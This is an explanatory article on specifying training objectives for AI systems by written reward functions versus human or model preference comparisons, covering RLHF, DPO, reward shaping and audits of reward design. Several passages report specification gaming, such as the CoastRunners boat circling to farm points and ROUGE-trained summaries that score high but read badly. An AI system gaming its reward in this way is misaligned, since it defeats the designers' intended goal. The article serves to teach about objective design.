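# Preference-based versus reward-based specification of objectives for training AI systems

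## How do reward-based and preference-based objectives work?

Training adjusts an AI system so that it does better on an objective, which measures how good its behaviour is. Developers specify objectives in two main ways. In reward-based specification, someone writes a rule that scores each piece of behaviour, and training pushes the system towards behaviour with high scores. In preference-based specification, people (or a model standing in for them) compare two pieces of behaviour at a time and pick the better one. Training then uses thousands of these choices to estimate which behaviour is better and pushes the system towards it.

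Both approaches belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, though some newer preference methods don't use trial and error. Written rewards are older than preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the preference-based approach to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. The approach was first used with simulated robots and games, and later became a standard part of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

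### One task, specified twice

The system being trained is called the policy, a rule that turns a situation into an action. When a language model is trained to summarize an article, the situation is the article plus any of the summary already written, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). A policy normally gives a probability to every possible token instead of naming a single one, so the same article can lead to different summaries on different runs.

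A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state, action or output. The return is the sum of those rewards over a whole course of behaviour. For a course of behaviour τ that passes through states s and actions a, Kaufmann and colleagues write it as

R(τ) = Σₕ γʰ R(sₕ, aₕ)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. A simulated robot learning to walk might collect a small reward at every step. Summarising is simpler, because the reward usually arrives once, when the summary is complete, and the return is then just the score of the finished summary.

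To specify the task by formula, a designer needs a score that a computer can calculate. The usual one is ROUGE, a family of measures that count how many words or word sequences a summary shares with a human-written summary of the same text. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used one of these, ROUGE-L, as the reward for a system that summarised news articles. For each article, the system produced one summary by sampling from its probabilities and another by always taking the likeliest token. Training made the sampled summary more probable if it scored higher than the other summary, and less probable if it scored lower.

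The ROUGE score rose from 35.49 after imitation training to 39.08. Human raters, who marked summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10, rated the ROUGE-trained system's readability at 4.18, compared with 6.76 for the system trained only by imitation. One of its summaries, of a motor-racing story, ended with "In. . . And. ." but still scored higher on ROUGE than the imitation-trained version. Training on a blend of the ROUGE reward and imitation raised readability to 7.04, but the ROUGE score reached only 36.90.

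In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) specified the same kind of task by comparison. They gathered several summaries of each Reddit post and paid labellers to choose the better of two. Each judgement yields a preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same situation, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

Stiennon and colleagues published a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between candidate summaries of posts. One post comes from a nervous 20-year-old planning a trip to the beach. One summary of it opens with "First date after 3 years in a relationship", and another with "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach". A labeller can prefer the second without saying how much accuracy should count against brevity, or how to measure either.

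### From choices to scores

A preference pair records which summary won. It does not record by how much, and it contains no number that training could try to raise. To get from choices to numbers, a designer has to assume a choice model, a rule that links what people value to which option they pick. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. (Rivals exist, and so do good reasons to doubt that people choose this way.) It supposes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

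P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose that summary A has a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller picks A 73% of the time. With a gap of 0 the prediction is 50%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%, and the prediction keeps rising with the gap but never reaches 100%.

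Adding 10 to every score gives A 11.5 and B 10.5, but the gap is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the new scores from the old ones. Doubling every score does change the prediction, to 88%, because the gap becomes 2. Under this model, the differences between scores are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary, so a summary with a score of 3 can't be judged good or bad without knowing what the alternatives score.

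*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares rewards learned from preferences to the Elo ratings of chess players. The difference between two ratings predicts who will win, while the absolute level is set by convention. Developers therefore choose the zero point for learned rewards themselves. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

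### How developers train a language model on preferences

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a model of the scores to preference pairs, then trains the policy to score well on that model. The reference case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

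During pretraining, which comes before either kind of objective is applied, a network learns to predict each next token in an enormous quantity of text. The resulting model is good at continuing text but may not do what a user asks. For example, it may follow a question with more questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows that gap by imitation. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on these with the same next-token method, using about 13,000 prompts. Both the policy and the reward model start from the resulting SFT model.

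The next step is to collect preference pairs. For each prompt in a separate set of about 33,000, labellers ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. Each ranking provides many pairs at once, since four ranked answers contain 6 pairs and nine contain 36.

The pairs then train the reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single score. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from an SFT model by replacing its last layer, the one that yields token probabilities, with one that yields a number. For a prompt x with chosen answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, training minimises the loss

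loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over all pairs. This is the Bradley–Terry formula turned into a penalty for surprise. If the reward model puts the chosen answer 1 point ahead, it gave the labeller's actual choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it puts the chosen answer 1 point behind, it gave that choice only 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Training nudges the network until its gaps fit the recorded choices as well as they can. The fit is far from perfect, partly because people disagree: the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with an accuracy of about 70%.

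In the last stage, the reward model replaces the labellers. The policy generates answers to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. PPO alternates between sampling a batch of the policy's outputs and updating the policy several times on that batch. It compares the reward with an estimate of the expected reward, then raises the probability of tokens that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. It also clips the update so that there is no benefit to moving the policy very far from the version that produced the batch.

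If the policy simply chased the score, it could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to rate highly. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Their full reward for a summary y of a post x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the summary, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Say that the reward model scores a summary at 2.0, that β is 0.1, and that the policy is now 100 times as likely as the SFT model to write this summary. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the penalty is 0.46 and the summary earns 1.54. Averaged over prompts and over the policy's own outputs, PPO is trying to make this quantity large:

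E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

Stiennon and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs similar to the human-judged text used to train the reward model. The penalty always compares the policy with the fixed SFT model, whereas PPO's clipping limits each update relative to the policy just before it. Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text, because RLHF alone had made it worse at some standard language tests.

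The procedure spread because of its results. In the summary experiments, labellers preferred the summaries of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Labellers also preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

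*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a fixed reference model. DPO needs no separate reward model and no fresh outputs during training, but it still assumes a choice model such as Bradley–Terry and aims at the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF.

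Recent open pipelines use both kinds of objective in turn. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data along with its models. The reasoning models go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as running a test suite or comparing an answer with a known correct one. The models in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting what text a model saw in training, go through the same stages in the same order, following the recipe of Tülu 3, an earlier Allen Institute model.

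### Form, source and optimiser

Discussions of RLHF often conflate three choices that a developer makes separately. The form of the objective is either a formula or a set of comparisons. The source of its signal may be people, models or automatic checks. The optimiser is the method that turns preference pairs or rewards into a trained policy, such as PPO or DPO. (Machine-learning engineers also use "optimiser" for the gradient-descent routine that adjusts a network's parameters, which PPO and DPO both rely on, but that meaning is not used here.) *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) divides current methods in a similar way, with separate modules for where the reward comes from, what shape it takes and which algorithm uses it.

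The choice of optimiser does not determine whether an objective is reward-based or preference-based. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO and tested it on Atari video games and simulated control tasks, where rewards are already defined as points in the game or formulas over positions and speeds. Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues ran PPO on scores from a reward model. PPO needs a number for each output and works the same way whatever produced that number. Christiano and colleagues learned rewards from comparisons but used two older algorithms instead of PPO. They remark that any suitable reinforcement-learning algorithm will do once the reward model exists.

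Preference comparisons don't have to come from humans. In some of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a short program that looked up the game's hidden reward and marked whichever clip had earned more as preferred. The policy was trained on a reward model fitted to the program's choices, not on the game's reward directly, but a written formula still determined every choice.

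Developers now do something similar on purpose. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert uses the example of asking a model to describe the ocean in all lowercase. A developer samples one answer with the lowercase constraint in the prompt and one without it, then uses a few lines of code to confirm which answer obeys the constraint. That answer becomes the chosen one, without anyone judging the quality of either. In mathematics, developers can choose a correct solution over an incorrect one in the same way.

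For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues applied a cruder rule at scale. They took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected answer from a small one in the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is usually better. The idea came from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that a policy can learn from the difference in quality within a pair even if neither answer is especially good. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of this pipeline, one version of the preference data contains 125,000 pairs from that rule and another 125,000 judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. DPO treats both kinds of pair the same way.

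*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024) compares training methods that use the same source of feedback. A large language model, Llama3-70B-instruct, judged summaries, and the researchers trained a smaller model on its feedback using DPO, PPO and KTO, a method that takes single answers marked good or bad. PPO produced clearly worse summaries than DPO. The researchers suspect the cause was the reward model, which PPO needs and DPO does not, because they built it from a model with 8 billion parameters that probably could not judge summaries as well as the larger model it was trained to imitate. If they are right, the result is weaker evidence about PPO as an algorithm than about the reward model used with it. Other findings that DPO outperforms PPO are often ambiguous in the same way.

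| Work | Form | Source of the signal | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | Formula | Word overlap with a human-written summary | A simpler policy-gradient method |
| *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* | Formula | Game points, simulator measurements | PPO |
| Christiano and colleagues | Comparisons | People, or a program reading a hidden reward | Two older reinforcement-learning methods |
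| Stiennon and colleagues | Comparisons | People | PPO |
| *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* | Mainly comparisons | A language model | DPO, PPO and KTO |
| Ettinger and colleagues, preference stage | Comparisons | A written rule and a language model | DPO |

### Two views of what comparisons do for the designer

The original argument for learning from preferences was that some objectives are hard to specify. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it or even demonstrate it. Their contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then compared clips lasting a second or two. With about an hour of such feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. On this view, the designer does not have to write the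 objective, because the reward function is learned from people's judgements. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly write that learning from feedback "circumvents reward engineering challenges", though they add that researchers dispute how far RLHF solves the deeper problem of matching a system's goals to human ones.

The opposing view is that comparisons only move the design work elsewhere. Lambert points to the labellers' instructions, which he calls "the spec that actually shapes the labels". For InstructGPT, these ran to pages of guidance on how to rank answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The number of points on the rating scale and the option of declaring a tie are also design decisions that affect the data. Lambert's more basic objection is that reinforcement-learning theory treats reward as a fixed quantity to maximise, whereas human preferences shift with time, wording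 and context, and reducing them to one number is itself a modelling choice.

The early experiments supply some evidence for this second view. In previous work, labellers had been happy with summaries that the researchers thought poor, so Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, initial training, a shared chat room for questions and regular individual feedback, until they agreed with researchers 77% of the time. They also kept only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long, to limit how often length decided a comparison. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the final models. Each of these decisions changes what the policy ends up optimizing for, though none appears in the loss function.

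A defender of the first view can still argue that instructions for labellers are easier to get right than a formula. Labellers use common sense to fill gaps in their instructions, whereas the ROUGE metric gave a high score to a summary that ended in "And." Whether this advantage remains depends on how much of that common sense the policy learns through the choice model and the reward model, and on how often the labellers are human.

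## Why is a reward function hard to write by hand?

A written reward has to score every outcome its author cares about, including ones the author never imagined. The standard example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI used to test reinforcement learning. Players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect the goal of finishing, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (2016). Instead, the trained system steered the boat into an isolated lagoon and circled there, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. The boat crashed, caught fire and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players, according to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025).

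DeepMind (2020) calls such behaviour specification gaming and attributes it to a misspecified task, not a flaw in the learning algorithm. Systems can also exploit learned rewards and automatic tests, but the mistake is easiest to trace in a reward function written by hand.

### Common errors in written rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses self-driving cars to show why a reward function is hard to write by hand. How good a drive is depends on progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' comfort and effects on everyone outside. The designer has to find a measure for each of these and combine the measures into a single number.

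If a reward function leaves something out, the trained system will be indifferent to it. A self-driving car rewarded for progress but not comfort may accelerate and brake violently, because the reward doesn't penalize this. A reward function can also include a consideration but measure it badly. The obvious measure of progress is the fraction of the route completed, but it gives the same score to a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

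Most designers then multiply each measure by a weight and add up the results, so the weights determine how much of one thing the system will give up for another. These weights are hard to choose because the measures rarely share a unit. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, lost time or a prison sentence, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. Measures can also overlap. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair bills counts damage to the car twice.

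Many reward functions also reward behaviour that is only a means to the goal. When success is rare, a reward given only for success leaves an untrained system little to learn from, so designers add terms for behaviour that usually leads to success. This is called reward shaping. One reward function for driving penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues repeat the standard textbooks' advice to reward outcomes and leave the method to the system.

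A safe form of shaping has existed since 1999, when Ng, Harada and Russell published it. The designer writes a function Φ that says how promising each state is, and adds the change in Φ to the true reward r:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the old state, s′ is the new one and γ, the discount factor, is the same number as in the formula for the return. Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back cancels it. With γ equal to 1, a boat that circles back to its starting point earns no net bonus from the loop. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove that, for tasks with no time limit, the bonuses shift the expected return of every behaviour by the same amount if all the behaviours start from the same distribution of states, so their ranking does not change. To use the method, though, a designer must first write the true reward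 separately from the hints.

Most designers choose the numbers in a reward function by trial and error. They train a system, watch what it does, adjust the reward and train again. The resulting reward may suit only the algorithm and conditions used for tuning. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers check that the reward works in the training situations they have in mind, but the system later encounters new ones, such as unfamiliar terrain. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of those training situations.

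### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for errors like these and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten in detail and had to write to the researchers, because only one of the ten publications specified its task in full. Of the 19 reward functions, 13 clearly included shaping. Eight of those were among the ten examined in detail, and none of the eight publications separated the shaping from the true objective. All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error.

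In one check, Knox and colleagues compared the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crashing car the higher return.

One of the seven came from the researchers who built CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Their reward gave 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed. It took off up to 2 points each for straying onto the pavement or into the other lane, and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway collects 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, then loses 2 for leaving its lane and almost nothing for the crash. It mainly loses the points it would have earned on the rest of the route.

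| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The intersection reward in the table is one of the two that ranked parking above crashing. It looks cautious: 1 point for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car which never moves waits out the full 20. They then asked what share of trips, p, would have to succeed for driving and parking to have equal expected returns:

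−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

The break-even point is p = 0.835, or about five arrivals for every crash. A car that crashed on one crossing in seven would earn more reward on average than one that stayed put. Dropping the time penalty would help only a little, since eleven arrivals would still outweigh one crash.

The other reward that passed the parking check breaks even at about one crash per kilometre. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that. By the same arithmetic, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of around 180,000, instead of 10, to break even at the drunk teenagers' crash rate. A designer would not arrive at that figure just by knowing that a crash is much worse than a delay.

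All seven rewards that favoured the crash were for simulated cars, and one was in a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and route lengths, though they expect that other reasonable assumptions would lead to the same conclusions. A more substantial defence of these rewards is that low crash penalties help a beginner learn, because a car that faces an enormous penalty may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, but someone still has to decide what that value is.

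### How experts write a reward

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people write reward functions for a problem small enough to have a known right answer. The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, and master's students or advanced undergraduates, from four American research universities. Each had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. They had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best results.

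The Hungry-Thirsty task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step. The aim is for the agent to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed with thirsty or not thirsty. Participants could have specified the aim directly by assigning 1 to both fed states and 0 to both hungry ones, and every available algorithm could learn from that reward, but 97% of participants added shaping. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

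Booth and colleagues computed the best possible behaviour under each final reward and checked whether it matched the best behaviour for the real aim. It matched for 83% of the rewards when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners. In the opposite-corner case, 16 of the 30 experts had submitted a reward that failed to specify the task.

Participants usually went wrong by scoring each state by how good it seemed. One gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being fed but thirsty, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty. With food and water in opposite corners of the smaller grid, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the ranking of states looks plausible. The agent collects reward at every step, so it receives a steady 0.3 for staying at the water hungry.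 The walk between water and food takes nine steps, and the agent has only about a 39% chance of completing it without becoming thirsty. Most participants (83%) reasoned about states in this way, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

Booth and colleagues also tested for overfitting, meaning that a reward suits one learning set-up at the expense of others. They retrained three standard algorithms on every reward a participant had tried, and counted the final choice as overfitted if an earlier attempt did much better with at least one algorithm. This happened for 15 of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. One of them abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with an algorithm called DDQN for one that scored 1,031. The test is fairly strict, since participants were competing to submit a good combination of reward and algorithm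 rather than a reward that works with any algorithm.

How well a reward function works can depend on the discount factor used in training. In computational experiments, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed the real task after training on them, then changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked them again. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, lists discounting as a separate cause of misalignment, alongside shaping and trial and error.

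Hungry-Thirsty is a single toy problem and an hour is a short time, but professionals also seem to design rewards by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward that way.

### Using preferences to check a written reward

Comparisons can be useful even if the designer keeps a hand-written formula. Muslimani and colleagues propose a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. An expert ranks several courses of behaviour, and the reward function ranks the same ones by their returns. The coefficient is a standard statistic, Kendall's tau-b, for how well two rankings agree:

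σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs tied only in the expert's ranking. The result runs from −1, for opposite rankings, to 1, for full agreement.

Suppose a reward function gives a safe drive 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. A sensible expert would rank staying parked higher. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs, so their rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. This shows that the rankings differ but doesn't measure how serious the difference is, because every pair counts equally.

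Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on the Hungry-Thirsty task. The practitioners saw an expert's ranking of 12 courses of behaviour, then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained the better policy 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the two rankings. They also rated the work as less demanding with the coefficient, at 1.96 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.19 without it. They took about half as long on average with the coefficient alone, but that difference was not statistically significant.

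Muslimani and colleagues computed the "expert" ranking in this experiment from the task's true metric, so it contained no mistakes and took no human time. The practitioners also only had to choose between rewards, not write one. The experiment therefore shows that a reliable ranking can expose a bad reward, but not how well the method works when a person supplies the ranking. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), covers learning a reward as well as tuning one.

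### Building a reward from objectives

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) proposed a procedure that divides the work between written terms and preferences. The designer starts by listing objectives and asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" serves the more basic objective of minimising time, and "avoid tolls" serves that of minimising cost. For each basic objective, the designer picks something measurable, such as the trip's duration in seconds or its price in dollars.

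The designer then draws a diagram of which quantities cause which others and assigns each quantity a measurement cost. An algorithm uses the diagram to remove redundant measurements by finding the set with the lowest total cost that covers every quantity of interest. A quantity is covered if the reward includes it or if all its direct causes are covered. This step can conflict with the advice to reward outcomes rather than means, because it lets a cause stand in for its effect. If the diagram omits another cause of that effect, the reward can miss part of the outcome.

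The reward is a weighted sum of terms, and preferences are used only to set the weights. The procedure generates pairs of outcomes for a person to compare. Suppose the terms are time and money, and the person would pay $5 more to arrive ten minutes earlier. That answer rules out every pair of weights under which ten minutes are worth less than $5. Each question is chosen so that the answer rules out a large part of the remaining possible weights, and the number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

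Shi and Knox offer proofs and algorithms but no test with users. Their procedure skips questions that earlier answers have settled, so the answers never contradict each other, but one careless answer can permanently exclude the right weights. A weighted sum may also be the wrong form for the reward function. In an earlier example from Knox and colleagues, a drive succeeds only if the car arrives without crashing, and adding up separate terms may fail to capture that condition.

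### Evidence that ordinary users can write rewards

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, found less reason for pessimism. They expected people without AI expertise to do better with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true at the end of a task, than with rewards. Fifteen people recruited online watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. The participants tried to specify each behaviour both as a goal and as a table of scores for taking particular actions when particular facts held.

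About 47% of the rewards were correct, compared with 18% of the goals. Many participants had listed facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which it later put down. When Rani and colleagues marked in the videos which facts stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In another version, which attached scores to facts alone, 67% of both were correct. A separate group of 15 picked which of three videos matched a given specification, with 93% accuracy for goals and 91% for rewards. But writing a reward took about 80% longer than writing a goal, and most participants found goals easier.

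This is good evidence against the assumption that goals are easier to get right, though the samples are too small to show that the two formats are equal. It conflicts less with the results from experts than it first appears to. More than half of the rewards in the main test were still wrong. The tasks involved no chance events, and a reward counted as correct if it reproduced the behaviour in the video. Booth and colleagues' experts also did well in the easy layout, and many of their rewards failed only when the food and water were further apart. Rani and colleagues did not test whether a reward would work in a new situation, or whether it balanced safety and speed correctly.

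### Judging a trade-off and putting a number on it

In many of these failures, the designer chose numbers that didn't match their own sound judgement. Anyone can see that a parked car is better than a crash, but seven published reward functions implied the opposite. In the slides for a talk, *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox lists "Judgment may be easier than control" among the reasons for using preferences. If people can judge the outcomes, a fitting procedure can work out the numbers from those judgements.

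Some trade-offs are hard to judge, and asking people for preferences doesn't make them easier. Knox and colleagues note that how bad it is to leave a passenger halfway depends on whether they were going out for urgent medicine or a snack. Passengers, pedestrians and manufacturers may also want different things from the same car. Rare risks are hard to compare too. People can judge from two short clips that a crash is worse than a delay, but almost any clip of a car that crashes once in 100,000 kilometres looks the same as a clip of one that crashes once in a million.

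A designer could describe the risks in words and ask which car is better, but the person answering would then have to decide how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth. Governments already make such decisions. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure for pricing small changes in the risk of death. Knox and colleagues suggest that driving rewards could also use money as a common unit. That would make the reward's terms easier to add up, but someone would still have to decide how much money each one is worth.

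## How much of the reward function does preference learning remove?

Preference learning can replace a hand-written reward formula, and some versions also do without a separate reward model. Recent theory defines objectives without any numerical reward. Each of these steps leaves the designer less to build, but the designer still makes decisions that affect what the system learns.

### Learning a reward from short clips

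Christiano and colleagues tested learning from comparisons on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, all of which already had written rewards. They hid these rewards from the learning system and used them only to measure the results.

Three processes ran at the same time. The first trained the policy with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using rewards predicted by a neural network. The second picked pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour and showed them to a person, who could choose either clip, call it a tie or answer "can't tell". The third kept refitting the reward predictor to these answers.

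The predictor assigned a reward to every moment of a clip, and the sum was the clip's score. The Bradley–Terry formula then used the scores to predict which clip a person would choose. People make some mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so the researchers adjusted the formula to assume a 10% chance that any answer was random. The predicted probability of a choice therefore never rose above 95%.

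The researchers trained three predictors on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their outputs. The software considered ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people the ones on which the predictors disagreed most. Disagreement was a rough guide to which pairs would be most informative, and on some tasks this method did worse than picking pairs at random.

Robots trained on 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, so 700 took less than an hour. In parallel runs, the short program made the choices from the true reward instead. Depending on the task, human answers were anywhere from half as useful as the program's to equally useful.

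The Atari games were harder. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human comparisons for each game, which took roughly five hours. When the program made the comparisons instead, the system matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but fell short of it on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human answers usually gave results similar to or slightly worse than the same number of answers from the program. On Q\*bert, the system trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

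The researchers then taught behaviours that had no existing reward, and this time they judged the clips themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 comparisons. A two-legged one learned to run on one leg from 800, and a car in the racing game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

For comparison, the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) published:

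reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

Here backroll is the speed of backward rotation, vel_act combines the robot's joint commands with its joint speeds, and backslide is its backward speed. The robot trained on this formula did flip, but OpenAI judged the result much less elegant than the flip learned from comparisons in under half the time. This is a single example, and the people who built the method judged it by eye. It does show that the comparisons replaced decisions such as giving height a weight of 0.3.

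### Why a learned reward sometimes beat the true one

Robots trained on 1,400 of the program's answers did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, even though the program used that reward to produce every answer. Christiano and colleagues think the learned reward was better shaped, because it assigned reward to any behaviour that usually came before a high reward, which gave the policy useful feedback earlier. They add that differences in reward scale, or in a setting that encourages exploration, might also explain the gain.

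Human judgement also provided reward shaping. In Enduro, a system that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns the points that would teach it to overtake. The labellers preferred clips in which the car made any progress towards passing another, and the system trained on their answers beat the one trained on the game's score.

In the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers also did much better than the program's. The researchers had told labellers to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful than the labellers' judgments. Some of the improvement therefore came from an instruction that the researchers wrote in English instead of in code.

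Knox and colleagues criticize written rewards for mixing the objective with hints about how to reach it, and these learned rewards have the same problem. If a predictor gives reward for both approaching and overtaking another car, its output doesn't show which of the two the designer wants.

### What the engineers still decided

People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. They also decided how many comparisons to collect and when to ask for them. For the robots, they collected a quarter of the comparisons from random behaviour before training began, then asked for them less often as training went on. They trained the Atari systems for 50 million time steps.

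In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and then left the predictor unchanged. On Pong, this sometimes produced a system that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same volley could repeat endlessly. The predictor had learned only part of the true reward, because the early clips didn't show situations a more skilled player reaches. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes.

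The written instructions also contained design decisions. For the one-legged robot, labellers had to prioritise movement to the right and use height only to break rough ties. For a robot arm reaching towards a dot, they had to prefer a clip where the arm stayed at a medium distance throughout to one where it was near for half the clip and far for the other half. Someone writing a formula makes the same decision by choosing whether to penalise the distance or its square.

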